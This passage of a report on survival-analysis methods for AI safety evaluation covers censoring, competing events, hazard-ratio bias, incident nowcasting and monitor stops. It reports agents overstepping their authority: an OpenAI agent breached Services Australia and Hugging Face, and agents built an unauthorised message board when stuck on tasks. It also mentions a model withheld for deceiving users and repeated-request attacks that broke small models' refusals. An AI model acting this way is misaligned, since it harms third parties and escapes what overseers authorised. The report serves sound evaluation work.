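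The method also assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. Without this assumption, a rising k may only mean that long tasks are harder from the start. Final outcomes usually can't show whether the assumption holds. They can refute it in special cases, such as when a longer task is easier, but if success declines with length, some model that satisfies the assumption will usually fit the data as well as one that doesn't.

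### Four experiments on the prefix assumption

Zhao therefore built a task to test the assumption directly. The model receives a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and at each step it multiplies the current number by one coefficient and adds another. A 24-step problem is exactly the first 24 steps of a 48-step problem, so any difference in accuracy on those steps must come from the longer version. Each of four preregistered experiments used 100 new problems, with eight runs at each length. The table shows how much less often the models got all the shared steps right in the longer version. Temperature is a setting for how random a model's output is.

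| Experiment | Model | Lengths compared | Drop in accuracy on shared steps (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, temperature 1 | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Analysis of causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
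| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

The assumption failed every time. In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the problem ended there, but only 573 of 800 did when it continued to step 48.

Most of the loss for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt. Doubling the lists while still asking for only 24 values caused a loss of 11.5 points, and asking for more values had little further effect. (The parts add up to the smaller total because a sentence Zhao added to the prompt seemed to help slightly.) For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the loss, and asking for more values also mattered. If the same is true of agents, a bigger job changes an agent's hazard from the first step, so a test on small jobs does not show how the early part of a big job will go.

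The experiments also gave direct evidence that the hazard rises within a run. If the hazard never rose, the chance of getting through all 48 steps would be at least the square of the chance of getting through the first 24. The measured chance was lower than that square by between 13 and 63 percentage points on average. This comparison uses two checkpoints in the same runs, so it doesn't depend on the prefix assumption. It shows that errors accumulated faster in the second half for at least some of the problems, though not necessarily for most.

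Splitting the problem restored the lower error rate. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct value at step 24, it failed about as often as on the first 24 steps of a short problem. In practice, someone would have to check the intermediate value before passing it on. The experiments measured arithmetic errors by two open models, not harm by agents, so they show that a rising hazard is possible but not how common it is.

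### Comparisons between systems that change over time

Frailty can also distort comparisons between two systems. Medical researchers often compare treatments using a hazard ratio, which is one group's hazard divided by another's. Suppose an update to the agent in the earlier example raises the chance of harm in every vulnerable scenario from 10% to 20% per attempt, while the other half of the scenarios remain safe.

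| Attempt | Hazard, old version | Hazard, new version | Hazard ratio | Cumulative incidence, old | Cumulative incidence, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 2.0 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 5.8% | 1.5 | 20% | 34% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 2.4% | 0.8 | 33% | 45% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.2 | 44% | 49% |

From the ninth attempt on, the new version has the lower average hazard, although it is twice as dangerous wherever harm is possible. Harm occurs sooner in its vulnerable scenarios, so fewer of them remain among those still without harm. Random assignment doesn't prevent this because, as *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* explains, it makes the groups comparable at the start but not among those still without an event later. The cumulative incidences, which include every scenario from the start, correctly show the new version as more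 harmful throughout.

Miguel Hernán made this argument about medical trials in a 2010 commentary, using the Women's Health Initiative trial, which compared hormone therapy with a placebo. The hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 1.81 in the first year, about 0.70 after six years, and 1.24 over the whole trial. Hernán pointed out that the therapy could be harmful throughout, even though the yearly ratios, taken at face value, suggest that it is harmful at first and protective later. If the therapy brings forward heart disease in the most susceptible women, those left in the treated group after several years are less susceptible than those left in the placebo group.

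The principle is sound, but it probably isn't the main explanation for this trial's results. Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, simulated trials with the same number of women and of heart disease cases (335) as this one, and a true hazard ratio of 1.81. Even when they assumed that a hidden trait multiplied a woman's hazard by 25, only one of 6,000 simulated trials gave an overall ratio as low as 1.24, and none gave 0.70 in the final period. Some more extreme assumptions made low ratios possible but still unlikely. The 0.70 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.14.

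A more ordinary cause is that 42% of the women assigned to hormone therapy stopped taking it during the trial. When Abrahamowicz and colleagues simulated this, the ratio fell much more clearly than it did with hidden susceptibility. Stopping can't be the whole explanation either, because the overall ratio among women who kept to their assigned treatment was 1.50, still well below 1.81. The effect of the therapy itself may have changed over time. In a study of dialysis patients, for example, those who received a kidney transplant had 2.8 times the hazard of death in the first weeks, but 0.3 times after a year.

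Frailty had little effect in the simulated trials because only about 2% of the women developed heart disease, too few to deplete the susceptible group. In other simulations by Abrahamowicz and colleagues, half of the participants had ten times the hazard of the rest, and the true hazard ratio for treatment was 2. The estimated ratio fell to about 1.2 by year eight when 57% of participants had the event within ten years, but was still about 1.9 when 14% did.

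Many attack tests on AI systems are closer to the first of these cases, because the attacks often succeed and scenarios differ enormously, as in the computer-use test described earlier. Harm is much rarer in ordinary use, but rarity alone doesn't remove the problem. If 1% of scenarios have a 50% chance of harm at each attempt and the rest have none, the average hazard falls from 0.5% at the first attempt to about 0.001% at the tenth, even though the share of scenarios that end in harm never exceeds 1%.

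Statisticians disagree about how much to rely on hazard ratios. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) discusses this selection effect and two other standard criticisms, and notes that some researchers still defend the ratio as a valid summary. Comparing two AI systems by cumulative incidence at the planned horizon avoids the selection effect, because every run that started stays in the count.

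### Studies that record when models fail

Three studies have applied survival analysis to language models by recording the step, turn or attempt at which each run first went wrong. Only one measured harmful behaviour.

The largest is *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, in which Bogdanov and colleagues ran 84,540 trials of the claim-or-defer game described earlier. In the game, which is based on the Stanford marshmallow test, taking one marshmallow ends the trial and waiting through all 20 steps earns two. Agents took the marshmallow at the first step in about 6% of trials and had taken it by the last step in 17.6%. This implies an average hazard of about 0.7% per step after the first, roughly a ninth of the first-step rate.

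The pooled hazard falls steeply, but the models differed. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had nearly flat hazards, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 had an early spike. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had two peaks, which no Weibull curve can produce. Some of the pooled decline must be due to frailty, because the trials mix very different models and instructions. The odds of giving in at a given step were 8.65 times as high for agents told to play a child as for those told to play an adult. The hazard may still truly fall for the models with an early spike, but checking this would require comparing runs of one model under one set of instructions. Giving in is also not a harm, or even a broken rule, since the instructions let the agent eat the marshmallow at any time.

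Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) studied how long models stick to a correct answer under pressure in *Time-to-Inconsistency*. They asked nine models 700 academic questions and followed each correct answer with up to eight challenges, such as a misleading claim or an appeal to expert opinion. The event they timed was the first wrong answer, which again is a lapse in consistency and not necessarily a harm. Across 36,951 turns, a sudden change between one user message and the next was associated with a much higher hazard of a first wrong answer. The strength of this association varied over the conversation, so a single hazard ratio would describe it poorly.

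Li and colleagues also describe the risk of failure as accelerating, mainly because models that allow for acceleration predicted later turns better. But the challenges differed in kind, so a change in hazard between turns may reflect the challenge rather than the length of the conversation. They also find that the total change in topic over a conversation protects against failure. This may be an artifact, because the total grows with every turn and only conversations that last can reach a high total. Yet they report that the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative change failed sooner, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

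The study's practical result is more convincing. Li and colleagues used one of their models to estimate, at each turn, the chance of failure within the next two turns. On 140 conversations held back for testing, the model raised an alert before the first wrong answer in 76% of the 88 that failed, and a false alarm in 19% of the 52 that did not. Such a monitor is useful if it predicts which conversations are at risk, whether or not length itself causes the failures.

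The one study that measured harmful behaviour is also the smallest. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, sent 60 harmful requests to each of three small open models, repeating each request word for word until the model complied or had been asked ten times. Another model judged whether each answer gave usable help with the request, which was the event in the survival analysis.

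| Model | Requests still resisted after 5 tries | After 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 57% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92% | 90% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 97% | 93% |

Phi-3 Mini's average hazard fell from about 11% per try over the first five tries to about 3% over the next five. Topol describes the other two models' hazards as largely constant, but they complied with only six and four requests in total, too few to show whether the hazard rose, fell or stayed level.

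Topol suggests that Phi-3 Mini's early failures mark a window in which its safeguards weaken. A simpler explanation is frailty, meaning that some requests were more likely to succeed than others. The model complied with 80% of the requests for misinformation but only 25% of those about illegal activities, so the requests clearly differed in difficulty. If every try began in a fresh conversation, as the protocol seems to require, nothing carried over between tries and each request's hazard was constant. The average hazard could then have fallen only because of differences between requests, or by chance.

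The conversation tests described earlier provide broader evidence on harm, but with the same ambiguity. Asif and colleagues' figures for Mistral Large 3 imply an average hazard of 18% at the first turn, about 7.5% per turn over the next three and 5% per turn over the four after that. This decline occurs within a single model, but the runs cover many scenarios and types of attack, and those where the model is easiest to break fail first.

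Where the hazard really does fall as use continues, the early tries are the most dangerous, and brief use consists only of early tries. Topol suggests that a model like Phi-3 Mini, with a high overall failure rate but a rapidly falling hazard, may suit brief, monitored interactions, but such a model is, if anything, less suited to brief use than to longer use.

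## How should runs that were cut short be counted?

A test planned for ten hours rarely gives ten hours of data on every run. Some runs hit a spending limit or crash, and in real deployments some users leave.

How to count censored runs, meaning those cut short, depends mostly on why they ended. If the cut-off was unrelated to how the run was going, it does little damage to the estimate, but otherwise it can make the estimate badly wrong. Most causes of a cut-off can be of either kind.

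| Cause | Unrelated to the run's risk, for example | Related to it, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Step or token budget | The evaluator sets one limit for all runs in advance | The evaluator gives promising runs more time |
| Timeout | The servers are slow that day | The agent is stuck in a loop |
| Crash | A machine loses power | The agent's own commands crash the machine |
| User leaves | A free trial ends | The agent has upset the user |
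| Model retired or updated | The developer announced the date long before | The developer withdraws the model after reports of harm |

Long agent runs are expensive, so evaluators often limit them. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) assigns each task a censoring time, which is the maximum number of interactions the agent is allowed. A limit that is the same for every run in one unit may vary between runs in another. A cap of 100,000 tokens might stop a terse run at step 60 and a wordy one at step 20. If agents write more when they are in trouble, such a cap removes the troubled runs first from a survival curve plotted by step, even though it applies at the same point in every run when exposure is measured in tokens.

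If every run has the same limit and the question is only about harm up to that limit, no correction is needed. For example, if all trials of the marshmallow game described earlier ran to step 20, the share of agents that had given in by then could be counted directly. Problems arise when runs stop at different points, or when someone wants a figure for a longer horizon than any run reached.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

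Suppose an evaluator plans ten runs of 10 hours each. One run causes harm at hour 2 and another at hour 6. Three stop at hour 4 because of a power cut, and five reach hour 10 without harm.

Counting the three cut-off runs as safe gives a risk of 2 in 10, or 20%. This is probably too low because it treats those runs as if researchers had followed them to the end. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues, 2021) explains the same problem with censored cases in drug trials. Dropping the three runs gives 2 in 7, or 29%. This tends to be too high because it removes runs that were harmless until the power cut but keeps runs that caused harm before it.

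The Kaplan-Meier estimator uses each run for as long as it lasts. At each time k when harm occurs, let n(k) be the number of runs still under observation without harm and d(k) the number that cause harm at that moment. The estimated survival curve is the product, over all such times up to t, of the shares that come through unharmed:

S(t) = product of (1 − d(k)/n(k)) for all k ≤ t.

| Hour | Runs still going | What happens | Share unharmed | S(t) afterwards |
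|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 causes harm | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 stop | 9/9 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 causes harm | 5/6 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 finish | 5/5 | 0.75 |

The 10-hour risk is therefore 1 − 0.75, or 25%. Counting expected harms gives the same answer. One of the six runs that continued past hour 4 caused harm. If the three cut-off runs would have had the same one-in-six chance, they would have added 0.5 harms on average, raising the total from 2 to 2.5 in 10 runs.

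A simpler method divides the number of harms by the total exposure. The ten runs lasted 70 hours in total, so the rate is 2/70 per hour, and the risk over 10 hours is 1 − e^(−20/70), also 25%. But this assumes a constant hazard. If both harms had come at hour 1, Kaplan-Meier would give 20% and the simpler method 27%.

With only ten runs, sampling error matters much more than the choice between these methods. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses Kaplan-Meier curves to show how many attack strategies a tester needs before an agent gives illicit help, and it includes a standard formula for the uncertainty. For the ten runs, that formula gives a 95% interval from 7% to 70%.

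In larger studies, the error from counting censored cases as safe can still be small. Stegherr and colleagues compared methods on 186 types of adverse event from 17 drug trials, and the simple proportion was off by less than 5% on average, relative to the best available estimator. It presumably helped that they treated many early endings, such as a patient giving up the drug, as competing events, which a simple proportion handles correctly. The error depended mainly on the amounts of censoring and competing events, so an AI evaluation that loses a third of its runs at different hours can't assume its error would be that small.

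### Cut-offs that depend on how the run was going

The 25% estimate relies on the three cut-off runs being like the six that continued. This is plausible because a power cut stopped them. It would be much less plausible if the three agents had crashed their own machines while trying to get around a restriction.

Suppose that in 50 of 100 runs, the agent misreads its instructions early on and will cause harm at hour 6 unless something stops it. The other 50 runs are harmless, so the true risk over 10 hours is 50%. The table shows how the Kaplan-Meier estimate changes depending on which 30 runs are cut short at hour 4.

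| Runs that stop at hour 4 | Runs still going | Harms at hour 6 | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of each kind | 70 | 35 | 50% |
| 30 in which the agent misread its instructions | 70 | 20 | 29% |
| 30 harmless runs | 70 | 50 | 71% |

Running 10,000 tests instead of 100 would make the estimate more precise without removing its bias. The evaluator also can't detect this bias from the times of harms and cut-offs. For example, if 30 of 100 runs are cut short and 20 of the other 70 cause harm, the data would look the same as if the cut-offs were random and the true risk were 29%.

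*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) states the condition for AI agents. For a given task, when a run is cut off must be independent of when its outcome would have been settled. Step and compute limits fixed in advance meet this condition, but a monitor that stops runs because they look likely to fail violates it. If the same monitor will operate in deployment, its stops may count as competing events instead.

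The words "for a given task" matter when limits differ between tasks. If easy tasks get two hours and hard ones get ten, then after two hours a curve that pools them describes only the hard tasks. The evaluator should draw a separate curve for each kind of task. There will still be no evidence about easy tasks beyond two hours.

Agents may also behave differently if they know their limit, perhaps by taking more shortcuts as it approaches. Bouke points out that the estimate is still valid for the limit used in the test, as long as that limit was fixed in advance, but may not hold for a different one.

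Raghu and colleagues saw both kinds of cut-off when they ran an agent 500 times on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent's own malformed output ended 192 runs, 145 reached the step limit, and 163 finished. The researchers excluded the 192 because malformed output may well be linked to failure. This avoids treating those runs as ordinary cut-offs, but the results describe only the other 308.

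Raghu and colleagues also warn that analysing only the finished runs would leave out the harder cases. The 145 runs that reached the limit averaged 30 steps, and the finished ones 9.9. This difference is limited evidence of difficulty, because a run has to be long to reach the limit. The study was about forecasts of whether the agent would succeed. When the 145 runs were included and scored as failures, the average score of one set of forecasts improved from −0.816 to −0.657 (zero is perfect), even though the agent and the forecasts were the same.

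Scoring an unfinished run as a failure helps avoid overstating ability in a test of ability, but recording it as "no harm" in a test of harm can understate the harm. Readers often can't correct for this, because 79 of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's audit don't distinguish runs that exhausted their budget from runs that failed.

### Worst-case bounds and ways to narrow them

An evaluator who doesn't know why runs ended can still put bounds on the risk. In the ten-run example, the risk is 20% if none of the three cut-off runs would have caused harm and 50% if all three would have. In the 100-run example, the bounds for the three rows of the table are 35% to 65%, 20% to 50% and 50% to 80%, and each range includes the true risk of 50%.

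When runs end early, the gap between the bounds equals the share of runs that were cut off before the horizon with no harm up to that point. For the 192 malformed runs on WebShop, the gap is 38 percentage points. That is too wide to be very useful, but it does show how much a single estimate would depend on an assumption about the missing data. The bounds don't include sampling error, which adds further uncertainty.

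An evaluator can do better by using what was logged before the cut-off. In the second row of the table, suppose the evaluator can tell from the logs by hour 4 which agents had misread their instructions. Only 20 of the 50 runs with misread instructions continued, so the evaluator counts each of those 20 as 2.5 runs. The 20 harms become 50 in 100, which is correct. This method is called inverse probability of censoring weighting, and it is one of the remedies Raghu and colleagues recommend for cut-offs that depend on the run. It fails if the logs don't contain the relevant warning sign, or if every run with the sign was cut off.

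Unlike medical researchers, an evaluator who has saved the state of a software agent and its environment can also restart a cut-off run from where it stopped, several times if necessary, to see how often harm follows. Raghu and colleagues used such continuations to check their method. Restarting a random sample of the cut-off runs would take less compute than extending all of them, and would replace the assumption with data.

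### Observation that starts late

Missing data at the beginning of a deployment can be as misleading as missing data at the end. Suppose a company starts logging each deployment two weeks after launch, and the hazard is 10% in the first week and 1% in each later week. Among deployments still free of harm when logging begins, 7.7% cause harm in weeks 3 to 10. The risk over the full ten weeks is 17.8%, so a company that presented its log as a ten-week record would report less than half the true figure.

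The log is good evidence about weeks 3 to 10, and the company can combine it with evidence about the first two weeks from similar deployments. Each deployment counts in n(k) only from the moment its observation begins. If the company logged 20 more deployments from launch and saw two harms in the first week, the estimated hazard for that week is 2 in 20, or 10%. Including the about 89 deployments that joined the log in week 3 would repeat the mistake of the Oscar study and lower the estimate to 2 in 109, or about 2%.

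Late entry can affect whole systems too. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of its tendency to deceive users. A comparison of released models therefore leaves it out. That is fine for a customer choosing among those models, but the comparison would understate how often OpenAI's training produces a deceptive model. Counting exposure from release also misses any harm a model does while its developer is still testing it.

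### Harms that come to light late

One such harm occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in an internal test broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the time as about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. According to Bouke, OpenAI detected the breach on 11 August, 54 days later. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, staff saw the email the next day, and the prime minister made the breach public on 24 September, 14 weeks after it happened.

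The number of harms on record therefore depended on when one looked, and in whose records.

| Date of the count | OpenAI's records | Services Australia's records | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 August | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 September | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 18 October | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A report on the 30 days after the breach would have shown nothing if written on the last of those days, but would have included the breach if written in October. So a harm count needs to specify both the horizon within which the harm must occur and the further time allowed for it to be discovered, as in "Harms within 30 days of launch, as known 120 days after launch."

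The wait matters especially when comparing an old model with a new one. Suppose one model launched in March and another in July, and on 1 September an evaluator counts the harms from each model's first month. Harms from the first model have had five months to surface, and harms from the second only one. The newer model may look safer for that reason alone. Counting each model's harms the same number of days after its launch removes this difference, provided that detection has not become faster or slower between the two launches.

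OpenAI's detection of breaches has probably become faster. According to Smalley and Greig, the company found the Australian breach while reviewing past activity after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Information Age describes a search through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Without the Hugging Face incident, the Australian breach might have stayed hidden much longer. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff for urgent review. If so, its incident records could show a rise in promptly detected breaches even if agents misbehave no more often than before.

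Detection took just over half of the 14 weeks. The rest passed between OpenAI's discovery and the public announcement, and OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have told the government in mid-August instead of waiting to give a full account. Legal deadlines can shorten only this second part. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, but that period starts when the company becomes aware of the incident.

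### Why the latest months in incident databases look safe

The same delays affect public lists of AI incidents. Bouke's audit gives the month of both the event and its disclosure for 19 incidents. The median gap is three months and the longest is 11. None of the 19 happened after July 2026, although the audit's last search was on 26 September. With a typical delay of three months, the list would look like this whether or not agents behaved better in August and September.

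Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, which collects media reports. Their data include 565 reports, several per incident, so the delay before the first report may have been shorter. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the OECD's database groups news within a four-day window, but articles about one incident can appear months or years apart, so a single incident may end up as several entries. Late reporting can therefore cause recent incidents to be undercounted and older ones to be counted more than once.

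Epidemiologists have a standard correction for recent months, called nowcasting. According to *Nowcast-It*, one common version comes from actuaries, who estimate claims for accidents that have happened but haven't yet been reported. Researchers have since used it for HIV/AIDS, Ebola and COVID-19. It starts with a table that *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* calls the reporting triangle, with a row for each month in which events occurred and a column for each reporting delay. Here is an invented one for AI incidents, as it would stand at the end of July if no report took more than two months.

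| Month of incident | Reported the same month | One month later | Two months later | Total so far | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| May | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| June | 11 | 5 | not yet known | 16 | 20 |
| July | 10 | not yet known | not yet known | 10 | 20 |

Incidents do not appear to have fallen since May. July's total so far is half of May's, but some reports arrive after the month of the incident. In April and May, the two complete months, half of all reports arrived in the month of the incident and 80% by the end of the next. Dividing June's 16 reports by 0.8 and July's 10 by 0.5 gives an estimated 20 for each month.

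The delays must be estimated from complete months. Of all 66 reports in the table, 62% arrived in the same month, but that share is too high because slow reports for June and July are still missing. Using it would put July at 16 incidents instead of 20. The corrected figures are also uncertain. Even if exactly half of reports arrive in the same month on average, ten such reports are compatible with about 13 to 30 incidents.

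The method has limits that matter for AI. It assumes that recent reporting delays resemble past ones, but better monitoring or a new reporting law would change those delays. Simple scaling also leaves a count of zero at zero, so it would not have revealed the Australian breach in July. And the method misses incidents that are never reported. Abraham and colleagues corrected for delay, growth in use and media attention, but still judged such models inadequate for determining risk on their own. They propose that panels of experts use the corrected figures to judge what stage a type of harm has reached, such as rare or spreading rapidly, instead of calculating an exact rate.

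## How do other endings, such as task completion or shutdown, change measured harm?

Once an agent finishes its task, harm can no longer occur in that run, unlike in a run stopped by a power cut. This makes completion a competing event, as are crashes and shutdowns if nobody restarts the agent. Treating these endings like power cuts overstates the risk. But even when harms are counted correctly, an agent can look safe merely because its runs rarely last long.

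### A model with several endings

Bouke models an agent's run as a series of attempts, up to a budget of K. At each attempt, the run either continues or ends in one of the ways below. The examples are for an agent told to free up disk space by deleting old logs.

| Ending | Hazard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised completion | s | The agent deletes the logs |
| Safe stop | g | It reports that the logs won't free enough space, and does nothing more |
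| Out-of-scope effect | e | It deletes a customer database |
| Stop by a monitor, if there is one | d | Security software suspends the agent |

If the agent tries to delete the database and the system blocks it, the run continues, because the agent can try again.

Each hazard is the chance that the run ends in that way at the next attempt, given that it is still going. Their sum, h, is the chance that it ends at all. If the hazards are constant, the probability that harm has occurred by attempt K is

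F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

The term (1 − h)^K is the chance that the run is still going after K attempts, so the bracket is the chance that it has ended for any reason. The fraction e/h is the share of endings that are harmful. If the hazards change between attempts, each attempt contributes the chance that the run reaches it multiplied by the harm hazard at that attempt, and F(K) is the sum of these contributions through attempt K.

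If a run can also end without harm, the risk of harm levels off as the number of attempts K grows, instead of approaching 100%. The limit is e/h, where e is the chance per attempt that the run ends in harm and h is the chance per attempt that it ends for any reason. For example, if each attempt has a 1% chance of harm and nothing else can end the run, harm is eventually certain. If the agent also has a 9% chance per attempt of stopping safely, only 10% of runs ever end in harm.

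The risk at a particular horizon depends on the size of the hazards as well as their ratio. If harm and completion each have a hazard of 1% per attempt, about 9% of runs have caused harm by the tenth attempt. If each has a hazard of 10%, the figure is 45%. Both risks level off at 50%, but the risk levels off much sooner when the hazards are higher.

An agent can't complete an impossible task, so it stays at risk of doing harm until it stops, something stops it, or its budget runs out. Six of the 22 incidents that Bouke reviewed involved tasks that agents could not complete within their authority. In one of them, agents built an unauthorised message board during a test. The 22% of the test's tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that a never-solved task was 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.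 Agents may have had more time to break the rules on these tasks, or being stuck may have made them more likely to do so at each attempt. The developer's figures can't separate these explanations because they don't include the number of attempts.

### Why a failing agent can look safe

Suppose agent X has a 2% chance of causing harm and a 20% chance of crashing at each step. For agent Y, both chances are 1%. A run ends only when the agent causes harm or crashes.

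| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harm hazard per step | 2% | 1% |
| Crash hazard per step | 20% | 1% |
| Risk of harm within 5 steps | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| Risk of harm within 50 steps | 9% | 32% |
| Risk of harm with no step limit | 9% | 50% |
| Risk of harm in 50 steps of work, restarting after every crash | 64% | 39% |

X is twice as dangerous as Y at every step it reaches, yet it looks worse than Y only through step 8 and looks better from step 9. With a 50-step limit, runs of X last 4.5 steps on average, compared with 32 for Y.

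The last row assumes that a restarted agent has the same hazards as before. That row applies to anyone who needs 50 steps of work, because they will restart X whenever it crashes. The 9% figure applies only if they give up after the first crash.

Setting a maximum acceptable risk doesn't solve the problem. Bouke derives the largest budget that keeps the risk at or below a tolerance ε, which is

K_max = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

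There is no limit if ε is at least e/h. With a tolerance of 10%, Y may run for 11 steps, while X may run forever. Bouke cautions that the formula assumes constant hazards that don't depend on the budget.

Unfinished runs also contain less harm in practice. *AgentS4D* (2026) tests agents on workplace tasks in which the danger comes from sources such as an uploaded file or a web page. Across 6,560 runs, it judged 71% of completed runs unsafe but only 28% of incomplete ones. Another 28% of the incomplete runs were inconclusive, but even if all of these were unsafe, the total would be only 57%.

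This doesn't prove that the unfinished runs would have been as harmful if they had continued. An agent that rightly refuses a dangerous task also leaves it incomplete, so the evaluator has to record why each run ended. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, sorts run errors into five kinds: policy refusals, failures of the connection to the model, running out of turns, software errors and empty outputs. A policy refusal may be a safe stop, while running out of turns is usually censoring. An empty output does no harm, but it would be a mistake to count it as caution.

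### Three estimates from the same runs

The Aalen-Johansen estimator extends Kaplan-Meier to data with several kinds of ending. At each time when harm occurs, it multiplies the share of remaining runs that cause harm at that time by the estimated chance that a run gets that far without ending in any way. Adding up these products gives the cumulative incidence of harm.

Suppose an evaluator plans 20 runs of 10 hours each. Two cause harm at hour 2, eight finish their tasks at hour 3, a power cut stops five at hour 5, and one causes harm at hour 8. The other four reach hour 10.

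| Hour | Runs still going | What happens | Chance of getting this far | Added to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2 cause harm | 100% | 100% × 2/20 = 10% |
| 3 | 18 | 8 finish | 90% | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | Power cut stops 5 | 50% | 0 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 causes harm | 50% | 50% × 1/5 = 10% |
| 10 | 4 | 4 reach the limit | 40% | 0 |

The Aalen-Johansen estimate of the 10-hour risk is 20%. The simple proportion of runs that caused harm is 3 in 20, or 15%. One minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate, with finished runs counted as censored, is 1 − (18/20 × 4/5), or 28%.

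The three methods differ in how much unseen harm they allow for. One of the five runs that continued past hour 5 caused harm. If the five runs stopped by the power cut had the same chance of causing harm, they would have added one harm on average, bringing the total to 4 in 20. The simple proportion leaves out this expected harm. Kaplan-Meier includes it, but also adds 1.6 harms for the eight runs that had already finished, bringing the total to 5.6 in 20.

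For agent X, one minus Kaplan-Meier gives a 50-step risk of harm of 64% if crashes count as censoring, and a 50-step risk of a crash of over 99.9% if harms count as censoring. These can't both be the shares of runs that end in each way, because each run ends only once and the two figures add up to more than 100%. The 64% is how often harm would occur within 50 steps if crashes never ended a run.

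The choice of method doesn't always matter. Stegherr and colleagues explain that the Aalen-Johansen estimate equals the simple proportion when there is no censoring, and one minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate when there are no competing events. In the marshmallow game in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency*, for example, an agent either claims the reward or reaches the step limit, so Kaplan-Meier is enough.

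The SAVVY project measured how much the choice of estimator matters in drug trials, using the 17 trials and 186 types of adverse event described earlier. Stegherr and colleagues found that one minus Kaplan-Meier averaged about 1.2 times the Aalen-Johansen estimate but was up to five times as high for some events. The simple proportion was close on average but understated the risk by a factor of three in the worst case. Such errors can change what patients read about a drug. European guidance calls a side effect "very common" if at least 10% of patients have it, and one minus Kaplan-Meier moved 14 of 86 events into that category from the one below.

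Assuming a constant hazard caused much less error than ignoring competing events. An estimate based on events per unit of time was about twice the Aalen-Johansen estimate when it ignored competing events, but usually close to it when it included them. The 20 runs above show the same pattern. They lasted 101 hours in total, with three harms and eight completions. Under constant hazards, the 10-hour risk of harm is 26% if completions are ignored and 18% if they are included.

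These errors often don't cancel out when comparing two groups. In the same trials, the simple proportion overstated the ratio of risks between treatment groups by up to three times, although it was about right on average. One minus Kaplan-Meier understated the ratio by up to four times. Similar errors are likely when AI evaluators compare an old model with a new one that crashes less, because the two models stay at risk for different lengths of time.

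None of the six medical safety guidelines that the SAVVY project reviewed addressed competing events, even though death is an obvious one.

### When a monitor or a person stops the run

Whether to count an intervention as a competing event or as censoring depends on what a company needs to know. Counting it as a competing event suits a company that will always run its agent under a monitor and needs to know how often harm occurs with the monitor in place. If the company worries about the monitor failing, it needs to know how often harm would occur without it, and censoring is the better fit.

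Drug regulators have a framework for this choice in the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), also called E9(R1), from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug trials. Researchers who follow it must define the quantity they want to estimate before they design a trial. They must also decide how to treat "intercurrent events", such as a patient switching drugs or dying, which affect what later measurements mean or whether they are possible. The end of a trial is not an intercurrent event, because it only leaves data missing.

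In one of ICH's examples, researchers may have to offer patients extra medication for ethical reasons but still want to know how they would have fared without it. In much the same way, an evaluator may have to let a safety monitor stop an agent before it does real damage but still want to know what the agent would have done.

Suppose a monitor stops 20 of 100 runs in the first hour, and 16 of those would otherwise have caused harm. Four of the other 80 runs cause harm.

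| Question | How to count the 20 stopped runs | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often does harm occur with the monitor? | As competing events | 4% |
| How often would harm occur without it? | As censored, with a correction for how the monitor chose them | 20% |
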